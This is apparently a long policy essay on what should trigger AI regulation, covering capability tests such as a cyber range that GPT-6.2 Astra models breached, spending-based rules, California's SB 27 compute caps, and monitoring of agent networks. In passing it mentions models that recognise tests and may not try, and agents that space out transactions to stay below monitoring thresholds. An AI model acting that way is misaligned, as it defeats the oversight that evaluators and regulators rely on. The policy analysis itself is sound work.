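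The most important problem was a misconfigured router, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Thesis9 reports that, in the institute's view, the models effectively began with a foothold in the network. The next version of the range will test starting with and without a foothold separately.

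In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that the institute thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The results relate mainly to the second condition, a novel attack on a hardened target from beginning to end. The models clearly met the parts about novelty and working from a high-level goal. The evidence for "from beginning to end" is weaker, because the router mistake let them skip some of the break-in. But a model needs to meet only one of the two conditions, and OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical using the browser and operating-system tests, which relate to the first.

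The test also separated the models the same way OpenAI's ratings did. Both models rated Critical succeeded, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which was rated High, failed. A compute threshold can't separate Sol from the other two if all three are above it.

### Putting capability into law

Existing laws rely on capability tests to some extent. The state laws require frameworks, and the EU's Code of Practice, a guide to complying with the AI Act, also asks developers to define measurable levels of risk based on what models can do. At least one level must be higher than the model has reached, but the developer sets the levels.

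The Center for Data Innovation would also use capability to decide which models the law covers. In an August 2026 article, it argues that the 10^26 threshold has no strong technical basis and will soon cover far more models than originally intended. No model had crossed the threshold when President Biden signed the 2023 executive order. Grok 3 was the first, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

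Under the proposal, Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works with developers on testing, to define frontier models in consultation with industry. The definition would be based on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk, and the center would update it regularly. Joshua Achiam, a researcher known for his work at OpenAI, has also argued for standards instead of FLOP thresholds.

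Much depends on how the body updates the definition. The Center for Data Innovation wants the category to stay relatively small and approvingly cites the EU's definition, which compares each model with the most advanced ones. But a model doesn't become less dangerous because a better one comes out. If a dozen companies can build something like GPT-6.2 Astra in 2028, a definition based on comparison with the most advanced models could exclude all of theirs, while a fixed definition based on the ability to attack hardened networks would still cover them. The fixed definition would cover more companies over time, which the proposal is meant to avoid. Better defences would be a good reason to raise the threshold, since the same model could then do less harm.

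Without a compute filter, the federal body would also have to decide which of the many small models to test. It could screen models with quick tests and reserve expensive ones for those that do well, but it would first have to find out about the models it needs to screen.

### Late tests and single models

Supporters of compute thresholds object that a capability test comes too late, because the model must exist before anyone can test it. By the time the developer has results, someone could have stolen the model or staff could be using it for their own work. Tests by outsiders can come even later. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before its release, and published the results about two weeks after the release.

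Developers can reduce the delay by testing partly trained models and by acting before they are certain. OpenAI did something like this with Astra when it treated "cannot rule out" as a reason for stronger precautions. A compute filter like Heim and Koessler's would also help, since a regulator can use planned compute to decide when testing should start.

Judging models by what they can do only works if the tests give some warning before a model becomes dangerous, and the Zero Energy range gave very little. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on it, and the next model the institute reported on succeeded in every completed run. The institute had expected the range to last much longer. If a developer waits for a model to pass the hardest test, the model may already be well past the threshold. Developers therefore need easier tests that show partial progress, and they have to take precautions when a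 model passes those.

The other main objection is that evaluators usually test one model at a time, while people may run it with better software, for longer, or as part of a team. GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The institute calls the Astra results "a floor, not a ceiling", and thinks a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human directing the model could improve them. A failed test therefore shows only that the model couldn't do the task under those conditions, assuming it tried. Some models recognise tests and may not try.

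Capability thresholds don't require such narrow tests, though. OpenAI's framework applies its thresholds to "covered systems", and Google DeepMind's refers to "models or systems", so both could include the scaffold and the other agents. An evaluator could give Zero Energy to a team of ten agents with a shared budget and apply the same definition of Critical. A company that plans to run its coding model as a team of agents should test it that way.

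Testing agents together is harder when they belong to different companies. The developer of the coding model can't test it with every agent it might later interact with, some of which don't exist yet. If groups fail in ways that no member does alone, each company's agent could pass that company's tests and the group could still be dangerous.

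## The case for regulating developers instead of models

A company can train a powerful model, never release it, and use thousands of copies for its own research. Its managers decide who may use the model, how well to guard it and which other systems it can reach. An entity-based trigger would bring all of this under the law by placing duties on the developer based on, for example, its research spending, regardless of which models it has.

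*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues at length for this kind of trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan want it for the new risks from the most advanced systems, which five to ten American firms produce. They would keep some rules about particular models and uses, but in a smaller role.

They are especially wary of regulating how AI is used. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required many businesses to write an impact assessment whenever AI might affect a decision about jobs, loans or other services. On their reading, it could have covered an employer who advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Users also can't do much about a dangerous tendency a model acquired in training.

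### Why not start from the model

Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and scaffold their models, so it is hard to say when a changed model becomes a new one. Suppose the company with the hypothetical coding model gives it another round of RL every month and improves the scaffold every week. If the law requires a safety report for each change, the company will have to write reports about trivial changes. If the law requires one only after a new pretraining run, the model could improve for years without a report.

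Counting compute raises similar questions. If a training run fails and the company restarts it from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice? If a regulated model invents a much cheaper training method, should the law also cover a small model trained that way? Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators could answer such questions, but expect the answers to go out of date quickly and differ between states. They also point to OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model that matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1's release.

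A capability threshold avoids these problems, but it gives developers an incentive not to investigate whether their models are dangerous, because discovering that they are would bring new duties. Independent testing would weaken that incentive, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the public to depend on developers' own investigations for the foreseeable future. They also want the law to help people find out which abilities and tendencies are dangerous, which is difficult if the law applies only after someone has found one.

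### Risks inside the company

Some of the risks that concern Ball and Ramakrishnan have little to do with any one model. A foreign government might steal a company's poorly guarded training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of their examples, a company has a highly capable agent with no knowledge of secret biological data and a much weaker model with that knowledge. Testing the agent alone would not show what the two could do together.

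Teams of agents raise the same problem. Hundreds of copies of a small model might be as dangerous as one large model, even though the small model took little compute to train. A rule that covers the company can require it to assess the whole team, even if the agents work only inside the company.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main precedent is finance. Banks and insurers change their products much more often than drug makers do, and a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, so many financial rules depend on features of the institution, such as its size. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, but a drug takes years to develop, and a pill rarely becomes riskier because of something the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. Widely used AI systems are more like bank products, because people keep finding new ways to trick them and the developer has to keep defending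 them.

The comparison with bank regulation is less helpful for deciding what regulators should measure. A supervisor can check a bank's capital against a required ratio, but nobody has an equivalent number for an AI company.

### Spending as a trigger, and the duties that follow

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a law that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. They also suggest variations, such as counting only spending on compute or combining a spending test with a compute threshold. They expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a FLOP threshold, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the models do.

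The dollar figure is still somewhat arbitrary. A California Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 describes an amendment that set the revenue test for large developers at $100 million to spare startups, but the final law set it at $500 million. Revenue is also a poor guide to what happens inside a company, and research spending is a better one, because a developer that keeps its best models to itself may earn very little from them.

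Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible duties without committing to any. The lightest version would require each company to report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in the systems it is training, storing or using. The company might also have to report any decision likely to add a lot of capability or risk, whether or not it calls the result a new model. A stricter law could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest option they mention is the licensing and continuous inspection that governments require for nuclear power plants.

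Such a law would still need capability tests, because a company's budget doesn't show whether its agents can break into a bank. The trigger only determines which companies have to test and report.

### California's SB 27

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. It is the most developed attempt to write an entity-based trigger into law. It would go beyond reporting requirements by limiting how much of their computing power the largest developers can use to make AI more capable.

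The California legislature has not yet considered the bill, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027. The bill's sponsors are Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Newsweek also reports that the draft Great American AI Act would override state laws on AI model development for three years, though nobody has formally introduced it in Congress.

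Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, go through the bill's provisions. They support it and have advised the Secure AI Project about it. By their account, it applies to a "very large frontier developer", which has to meet two conditions:

- It spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the past twelve months, counting compute and staff pay.
- It has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

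From 1 April 2027, such a company could use only a set percentage of its compute for frontier research. Training, experiments and running AI agents would all count towards the cap. Including agents matters because a company may soon do much of its research by running finished models.

The other limit is a delay before a company can use a frontier model to automate frontier research. For a set period after the model's weights last changed, the company could train and evaluate it, offer it to customers and use it for safety and security. The company also could not use the model's output to significantly improve its own architectures or training methods during that period. The delay is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build the next one faster.

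The bill doesn't yet give the percentage or the length of the delay, so nobody can say how much it would slow a company. From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could also restrict progress in other ways or require a minimum share of compute for safety. According to Data Governance Signal, the office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets five laboratories and that the office would adjust the caps quarterly.

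Companies would also publish monthly reports on their models' capabilities and how they divide their compute, though independent checks would not begin until October 2028. The attorney general could seek court orders and fines. According to Lifland and colleagues, the maximum fine per violation per day would be $1 million or a percentage of global revenue, whichever is greater. The bill also leaves that percentage blank.

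### A company with no model above 10^26 FLOP

The coding company shows what difference this trigger makes. Its base model took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain. Suppose the company never pretrains another, and instead gives this one a monthly round of RL that takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. After a year, the total is:

1.8 × 10^25 + 12 × (1.8 × 10^24) ≈ 4 × 10^25 FLOP

At that rate, the model would need 46 rounds, or nearly four years, to cross the American threshold of 10^26.

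Meanwhile, the company runs 20,000 agents on its own AI research, and each generates four million tokens a day. At two operations per parameter for each token, the agents use about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. That is two-thirds of the compute used in pretraining, but it doesn't count towards the threshold because it is used to run the model.

Suppose the company spends $900 million a year on computing for this research and $400 million on the staff who do it. It sells access to an older version of the model and earns $200 million. Under SB 53 it isn't a frontier developer, so it has no duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover it because it spends $1.3 billion. SB 27 would cover it too, because it also has a model above 10^25 FLOP.

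Suppose legislators set SB 27's cap at 20 percent and its delay at three months. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a developer that uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research. If the coding company did the same with 50,000 chips, it would have to cut that research from 32,000 chips to 10,000. The monthly RL, the experiments and the 20,000 agents would have to share the remaining 10,000 chips.

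The delay would apply to every monthly update, because each round of RL changes the weights. The company would have to wait three months before using each new version for research. Customers could use December's version immediately, but the company's research agents would have to run September's or an older one. The company could still make those agents more effective without waiting by improving their scaffold, which doesn't change the weights.

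The company could also get around the bill with smaller models. Training a model with 50 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the bill's threshold. Lifland and colleagues warn that the cap and the delay don't cover models that small. They think a new model below the threshold could probably beat the older, larger model that a company would have to use during a delay of several months.

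As Lifland and colleagues read the bill, the $1 billion test also counts only spending on models above 10^25 FLOP. If the coding company moved $350 million of its research to smaller models, its qualifying spending would fall to $950 million and it would escape both limits. The bill has this weakness because it still defines a frontier model by FLOP. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

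### Cost and concentration of power

SB 27 would hurt companies this large mainly by reducing their research compute, by about two-thirds in the coding company's case. In Larsen and Dean's example, most of the compute taken from research goes to serving customers, whose share rises from 19 to 51 percent. That would bring in revenue if there were enough demand. The bill's supporters hope to gain time. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid burst of AI-driven AI progress, by a year.

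Supporters also argue that companies can't slow down alone. White quotes Becker, who says a "race dynamic" is overtaking safety checks, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who says companies fear falling behind. Limiting all the leading developers at once would reduce that fear, at least among those that California can regulate.

A percentage cap would affect them unequally. At 20 percent, a company with 500,000 chips could still use 100,000 for research, ten times as many as the coding company. The cap might barely affect a firm with many customers, while a research laboratory with few customers would have to change most of what it does. Mowshowitz (2026) mentions in *RTFB* that Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, is worried about fractional compute caps, although he supports other parts of the bill.

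David Sacks's worry about strengthening the best-funded laboratories applies less here, because the limits cover only very large spenders. Mowshowitz argues that SB 27 would leave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worse off. Smaller rivals could keep using all their compute for research until their spending reached $1 billion. Mowshowitz endorses the bill and thinks it follows, and sometimes exceeds, the recommendations in a November 2026 report from Governor Newsom's administration.

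But power can also build up inside a company that keeps its best models for itself. SB 27's delay would help with this, since customers could use a new model for research before its developer could. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, discusses a simpler proposal from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to require companies to make a model public before using it for their own AI research. Mowshowitz fears that this would create perverse incentives. For instance, a company that wanted to use a model for its own research would have a reason to release it before it was safe. SB 27 doesn't create that incentive, because its delay runs whether or not the company releases the model.

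The bill would also give a state agency great influence over the pace of an industry. The required findings offer some protection against misuse of that power, but how much depends on how specific the final text is.

### Small, foreign and open-weight developers

The hardest case for an entity-based trigger is a small company with a dangerous model. Governor Newsom raised this problem when he vetoed SB 1047. MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* explains that SB 53's author responded by requiring transparency reports from all frontier developers, not just large ones. A trigger based only on spending would drop that requirement for small developers.

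Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to many developers, but argue that the leading firms would still create risks and that society would need those firms' models for defence. That is a good reason to regulate the largest companies, but it doesn't address the risks from other developers. To deal with those risks, Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly suggest making critical infrastructure harder to attack. They think strict controls on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation.

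Any state law would have difficulty regulating foreign developers, and a spending test adds to the difficulty. A company in a country with lower wages or subsidised chips could do the same research for well under $1 billion, and California might not be able to check its accounts. Becker, quoted by Newsweek, responds to worries about foreign competition by arguing that America won't win a race by building "a system we can neither understand nor control". Lifland and colleagues hope that slowing American companies would buy time for an international agreement, but a state bill can't make other countries accept one.

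Open-weight developers, which publish their models' parameters for anyone to download, can meet a spending test like any other company, but they no longer control how people use a model once it is published. Someone could download it and connect ten thousand copies to the internet without spending anything on frontier research. The same gap exists with closed models. Lifland and colleagues point out that a startup could immediately use a large developer's newest model for AI research, and the work wouldn't count towards the developer's cap. Rules for large developers therefore leave out many of the people who run agents.

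## The case for triggers on deployed systems and groups of agents

Someone who runs thousands of agents on a downloaded model hasn't trained anything, so no training-compute threshold applies to them. The developer probably tested the model months earlier, one copy at a time. Some researchers would therefore regulate the model together with the tools, permissions and computation it is given and the agents it works with.

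This would also change who has the duties. Rules about training or research spending fall on the developer, while rules about running systems can fall on the company that builds a product on the model, the business that uses the product, or the cloud provider that rents out the chips.

### Gains that don't come from the model

Developers do most of their capability testing before they release a model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this works less well as more progress comes from "non-model gains", improvements that don't depend on a better base model. Ordinary RL doesn't count as a non-model gain, because it changes the model's parameters and the developer can test the result before release. But RL has also taught models to make good use of long running times, which increases one kind of non-model gain.

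That kind is inference gain, the improvement from using more computation to run a model. Goemans and colleagues give the example of Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with about 4 billion parameters, which performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini once researchers had it generate many answers and repeatedly combine them. A developer can test a model with the amount of computation it expects people to use, but a determined user may use far more. Goemans and colleagues also worry that criminals could get what they need by running an open-weight model for longer, instead of having to get around a leading model's refusals. Ord expects longer running times to make open-weight models less important, since the parameters are of little use to someone who can't pay for the computation.

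Systems gain comes from what people build around the model, such as tools, elaborate prompts, narrow fine-tuning and teams of agents. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw. Outsiders have since built similar systems, and in autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code for cyber espionage. A scaffold costs little compared with pretraining, and anyone can copy its design once it is known, so a developer can't expect to have tried the best scaffold before release.

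Asset gain comes from connecting a model to something its developer doesn't have, such as a government's classified data on pathogens or its secret list of software flaws. The developer can't test the model with that asset and can hardly estimate how much the asset adds. Goemans and colleagues cite evidence that specialised data can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would. Few organisations hold such assets, though, so this is a narrower problem than cheap scaffolds or longer runs.

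Three further developments could cause similar trouble later. When a model controls a robot, its mistakes can injure people. A model that keeps learning after release may lose its safety training, so that people are no longer using the model the developer tested. When very many agents depend on one another, for example in financial markets, one failure can set off others that nobody could predict from the model alone.

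Goemans and colleagues would still have developers test models, but for what a person with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than for the most it can do. They also discuss rules for the developer's organisation, much like Ball and Ramakrishnan's, and three other forms of governance.

System governance applies to companies that build products on a model. If a product is much more capable than its base model, the company would test it for dangerous abilities and add safeguards, as many model developers do now. Agent governance deals with delegation: what an agent may access, how others can identify it, and which protocols agents use to communicate. It would also include testing several agents together.

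Cloud governance would rely on the companies that rent out computing to verify customers' identities, scan some of their activity for signs of misuse, or look for unusual patterns of inference compute. These signals are more useful in combination. If a classifier flags possible work on pathogens just as a customer's compute use jumps, the cloud provider might have grounds to inspect specific logs. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that privacy law, contracts and cost may prevent much of this.

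Critics can reply that the base model still limits what a scaffold can do. Big Sleep and many other impressive scaffolds used models at or near the frontier, and *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) found that models trained with more compute score higher at any given inference budget. Goemans and colleagues answer that even if the best models stay ahead, everyone else keeps getting access to more capable systems, so more people can do something dangerous. This answer is convincing for harms that require a fixed level of ability, such as making a known pathogen, but less so for hacking, where the defenders may have the best models too.

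### The Inference Gap and its three reforms

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the compute thresholds in the EU AI Act, the revoked American executive order and a voluntary British code, and finds that none attaches any duty to inference. *The Inference Gap* (Caparelli Piochi, ICML 2026) proposes three requirements to fill this gap.

These triggers respond to three problems. A model below the training threshold can match frontier models if it reasons for longer. Safety tests run at a fixed reasoning budget go out of date when the developer raises that budget. Outside auditors can't see the hidden reasoning of closed models, and the reasoning they can see doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

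Caparelli Piochi's example of the first problem is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a third of the European threshold, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. R1's gain came partly from training and not only from inference, because DeepSeek used RL to teach the model to reason at length. A good test before release would therefore have found the new ability.

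Suppose the company with the hypothetical coding model lets customers choose how long the model reasons, up to 200,000 tokens per call. Under the first reform, the company would declare that maximum, and auditors could check it against signed technical specifications and logs. Under the second, it would run its dangerous-capability tests at 200,000 tokens, not just at a lower default. Under the third, it would keep complete records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses and show them to auditors on request. It would also disclose any reasoning that doesn't appear as text, and any training on the reasoning that could make the records less faithful.

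Caparelli Piochi would add these requirements to the EU's Code of Practice as technical annexes, and thinks none of them needs a research breakthrough. That seems right for the declaration and the tests. But logging is only useful if the recorded reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, which Caparelli Piochi concedes is an open research problem. The declaration also doesn't work for open-weight models, because the developer can't control how long other people run them.

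The declaration has another weakness when the model runs as an agent, because an agent may call the model hundreds of times in one job. Five hundred calls at the maximum use 100 million tokens, though every call stays within the declared limit. Caparelli Piochi describes a hacking agent whose base model looks safe when tested alone at a standard budget. Once the agent can run code and search the web, it lists a target's weak points, tries attacks and looks up newly disclosed flaws. A limit per task would suit this case better than a limit per call, but somebody would have to decide where one task ends.

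Any such limit on a single task would also have to be far below the existing thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, because even a job of this size uses only a tiny fraction of the coding model's pretraining compute. Nobody has yet worked out which figure would separate dangerous jobs from jobs that are merely long.

### General ability in a network of lesser agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. They think AGI might first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general by itself, and call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. Most safety research assumes instead that one developer will build AGI and can test it before release.

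In their example of how agents combine skills, a group of agents produces a financial report. One agent coordinates the work. It has a second agent search for market news and company filings, a third extract the figures, and a fourth write code to analyse the trends. The coordinator then combines the results into a report that no agent in the group could have produced alone.

Economic incentives could make such networks grow. A frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses may prefer cheap specialized agents and software that sends each task to the right one. Standard protocols already help agents find and use one another's skills. The network's abilities could grow slowly, or jump when someone introduces much better coordination software. Companies might not test for AGI, since none would have set out to build it.

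Producing a financial report is a long way from general intelligence, and the hypothesis relied partly on the weaknesses of individual models in 2025. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models couldn't manage software tasks that take a person three hours. Single agents have since improved a lot, as the Zero Energy runs showed, so one model may well become general before any network does. But the case for overseeing groups doesn't depend on AGI, because a network that was only good at fraud or hacking would be harmful enough to justify oversight.

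To detect patchwork AGI, Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve tasks beyond any member's ability, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They also propose that agents trade in controlled markets with automated monitoring. If some agents took over a large share of the computing power, created new agents unusually fast or suddenly did much better on benchmark tasks, the monitors could quarantine them and limit their resources. A surge in transactions could trigger a circuit breaker, as on a stock exchange, which would slow some agents down or pause most activity in the market.

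Most of this doesn't exist yet. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), for instance, proposes an agent economy that monitors individual agents and pairs of agents but has no way to detect a cluster forming across the whole network.

### Official frameworks in Singapore, China and the EU

Singapore's advisory *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends that companies assess each use of agents by how bad a mistake would be and how likely one is. A mistake is worse if the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, change records as well as read them, or take actions that are hard to undo. A mistake is more likely if the agent plans its own work, has a complex task or belongs to a group of agents that hand tasks to one another. The framework gives no numerical thresholds.

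*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a separate project with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sets out research priorities and ten principles for managing agents. For example, agents should have only the permissions they need, and people should be able to trace each agent's identity. One principle covers the stability of groups of agents, where practice is less mature. The consensus is "not a policy document", so it creates no duties.

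Chinese regulators have gone further. On 8 May 2026, three government bodies issued a joint policy on agents, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. An official said that agents' high autonomy and elevated permissions bring security risks, according to a translation by Sinocism. The policy separates decisions that only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those it may make by itself. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide where companies may use agents and apply measures such as filing, testing and recalls.

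The EU's AI Act has strict rules for "high-risk" systems, and a system usually counts as high-risk because of its purpose, such as screening job applicants. In *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, Faroldi (2026) objects that this test doesn't fit general agents, which have no definite purpose. If the provider says an agent's purpose is "helping users", an assessor learns nothing about what could go wrong. An agent can also combine harmless steps into a harmful sequence its provider never thought of.

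Faroldi proposes a separate risk assessment for agents. For a coding agent that can't leave its test environment, assessors would set constraints on its behaviour and estimate how likely it is to violate them. Faroldi doesn't think anyone can make such an estimate for a truly general agent.

The European Commission dealt with part of the problem in draft guidelines published in May 2026. Nugteren explains in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that the Commission would assess several components as one system if together they influence a high-risk decision. A company therefore couldn't escape the rules by splitting a hiring tool into five agents. But the draft doesn't cover agents from different companies that cause harm together without sharing a high-risk purpose.

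Yousefi and colleagues propose a "Risk Jump", which would classify any highly autonomous system as high-risk, whatever its purpose. Nugteren thinks the Commission should seriously consider the proposal, but would refine it to also consider whether an agent can act unprompted and which tools it can access. A political agreement has postponed the high-risk rules, which gives the Commission more time to decide.

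### Five candidate triggers

| Trigger | Who has proposed something like it | Duty that would follow | Use in law or official frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference compute per task | Caparelli Piochi, per call; Goemans and colleagues, as a warning sign for cloud providers | Declare the maximum and test the model at it; inspect logs after unusual use | None in the EU or American state laws |
| Number of agents under one operator | Tomašev and colleagues, as the rate at which agents create new ones | Quarantine the agents and limit their resources | No fixed number; China's AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0 uses scale of deployment as one factor in classifying systems |
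| Level of permission | Yousefi and colleagues, through autonomy; Nugteren, through autonomy and access to tools | Meet the EU's high-risk rules, including human oversight and incident reports | Singapore's guidance and China's policy; not a separate trigger in the EU |
| Ability to act across organisations | Nugteren | Test interactions, give agents verifiable identifiers, investigate incidents jointly | A risk factor in Singapore's guidance; the EU's high-risk rules require providers to analyse interactions |
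| Use for AI research | Goemans and colleagues; the drafters of SB 27 | Test the system; under SB 27, wait before using a new model and keep within a compute cap | Not a trigger in the EU or American state laws; California has not yet considered SB 27 |

Level of permission is the most practical of these, because the operator sets it before an agent starts work. Few duties would apply to the coding company's ten agents if they could only read code and suggest changes, but more would apply if they held the passwords to customers' systems or could spend money. However, a permission is only a reliable limit if the agent can't get around it. On the Zero Energy range, the Astra models started without any passwords and still took control of the research network. A permission trigger should therefore be combined with a capability test, at least for models that are good at hacking.

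The number of agents is much easier to manipulate. An operator could replace ten agents with one that runs ten times as long, and many systems create agents briefly for a single task. According to Casper and Mindermann, Anthropic already limits how many agents can run at once in a session of one of its products, and how far they can delegate work. A platform can therefore count agents within a session, but a legal limit would also require adding up an operator's agents across sessions and platforms.

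Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed threshold, for instance by spacing out their transactions, so they propose keeping the exact triggers secret and changing them over time, as financial auditors do. Secret triggers could work for monitoring, but they are a poor basis for legal duties, since a business has to know when a law applies to it. A law could set a public threshold for who must accept monitoring and keep the triggers used in that monitoring secret.

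Use for AI research is the only one of the five triggers that depends on the purpose of the work. It would cover the 20,000 research agents in the earlier example, which the American compute threshold misses. But the same agents might write a customer's website in the morning and training code in the afternoon, so the operator would have to record what each task was for.

### Ordinary business software

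Many harmless businesses also run agents with permissions. A shop's customer-service agent may read personal data, issue refunds and email people outside the company. That agent could meet the tests for permissions and for acting across organisations, and a chain with hundreds of branches could meet a test based on the number of agents. Goemans and colleagues accept that most systems built on frontier models don't extend what AI can do, and that making their providers follow frontier safety practices may be neither feasible nor useful.

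They would therefore limit the extra duties to systems that are much more capable than their base models, especially in coding, AI research and cybersecurity, and leave the rest to existing laws such as product liability and consumer protection. That would exempt the shop but not all ordinary software, because coding assistants are a very common business product. Someone would also have to test a system to know how much it adds to its base model, and Goemans and colleagues admit that finding the relevant providers among so many is hard.

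China's policy puts lighter duties on agents for ordinary uses such as office work and entertainment, which mostly face self-assessment, reporting and the rules of the platforms they run on. A company can apply the same idea within a single system. In a case study published by IMDA, the software company Dayos sorted the requests handled by its IT support agent according to how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, by itself, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 percent, it proposes a repair that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

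This scheme keeps the burden of oversight low, because a password reset requires little more than a log and an occasional audit. But Dayos sorted the actions itself, and a careless company could put them all in the lightest group. The scheme is also designed for business mistakes, not catastrophes. A regulator worried about catastrophes would have to decide which actions belong in the strictest group, or at least check how companies decide.

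Nugteren focuses on agents that interact across organisations, because a provider that controls every agent in a product can observe and test them together. A trigger limited to such interactions would exempt a document assistant that uses several small models internally, but would cover a shop's agent that orders stock from a supplier's agent. It would also exempt the 20,000 research agents, because they all work for one company.

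A trigger could instead combine two conditions, so that duties apply only when agents can make hard-to-undo changes outside their own organisation and their base model has reached a dangerous capability threshold. Most shops could avoid those duties by using a cheaper model, which would probably be good enough for refunds. The coding company couldn't avoid them so easily, because its customers pay for the same bug-finding skill that could put its model over the threshold.

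## Whether training compute still tracks capability under reinforcement learning

The hypothetical coding model gained most of its skill from an RL stage that added a tenth to its training compute. Few real developers publish enough information to check whether that is typical. DeepSeek and Thomson Reuters have published nearly enough, so regulators' formulas can be applied to their figures.

### Which operations the law counts

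SB 53 counts the compute used for later RL as well as the original training run, but the California Legislature didn't specify whether developers should include failed attempts, synthetic data or the models that score the attempts. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, which seems to leave out a startup that adds a little RL to someone else's very large model.

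A developer that the law already covers may also have to publish a new transparency report after a round of RL, even if that round adds little to the model's total training compute. The duty applies when the developer releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Large developers set out in their own frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial.

European rules are more detailed. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers of the largest models should generally count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. If a company generates 100 synthetic examples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute used to generate all 100. By the same logic, the coding company would count all sixteen attempts at a bug, including the twelve that failed.

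The Commission does not count compute used for safety tests or for research that only informs the staff. It also does not count compute used to train reward models (separate models that score attempts during RL) or the larger "teacher" model in distillation.

Epoch AI, in an analysis written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, considers omissions like these serious. OpenAI researchers credited their reward models for a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. DistilBERT, an early language model trained by distillation, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute. But counting the teacher's compute would also cause problems, because one compute-intensive teacher can have hundreds of small students, most of them harmless.

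Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that regulators would have to stretch the AI Act's wording on "cumulative" compute quite far to cover reasoning models. The guidelines, published later that year, address much of this problem by including RL compute. But including it helps only if the amount of RL compute indicates how much capability the model gained.

### Three weeks at Thomson Reuters

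The Commission lets providers estimate compute from either the model or the hardware. The hardware-based formula is:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they run, H is the maximum number of operations each chip can perform per second, and U is utilisation, the fraction of that maximum the chips achieve.

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a real training run to which this can be applied. Thomson Reuters, the news and legal information company, took Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B and trained it further for legal, tax and journalistic work, using RL as well as more training on text and examples. The team had at most 368 Nvidia B200 chips at any time, and the final run took three weeks and cost under $450,000.

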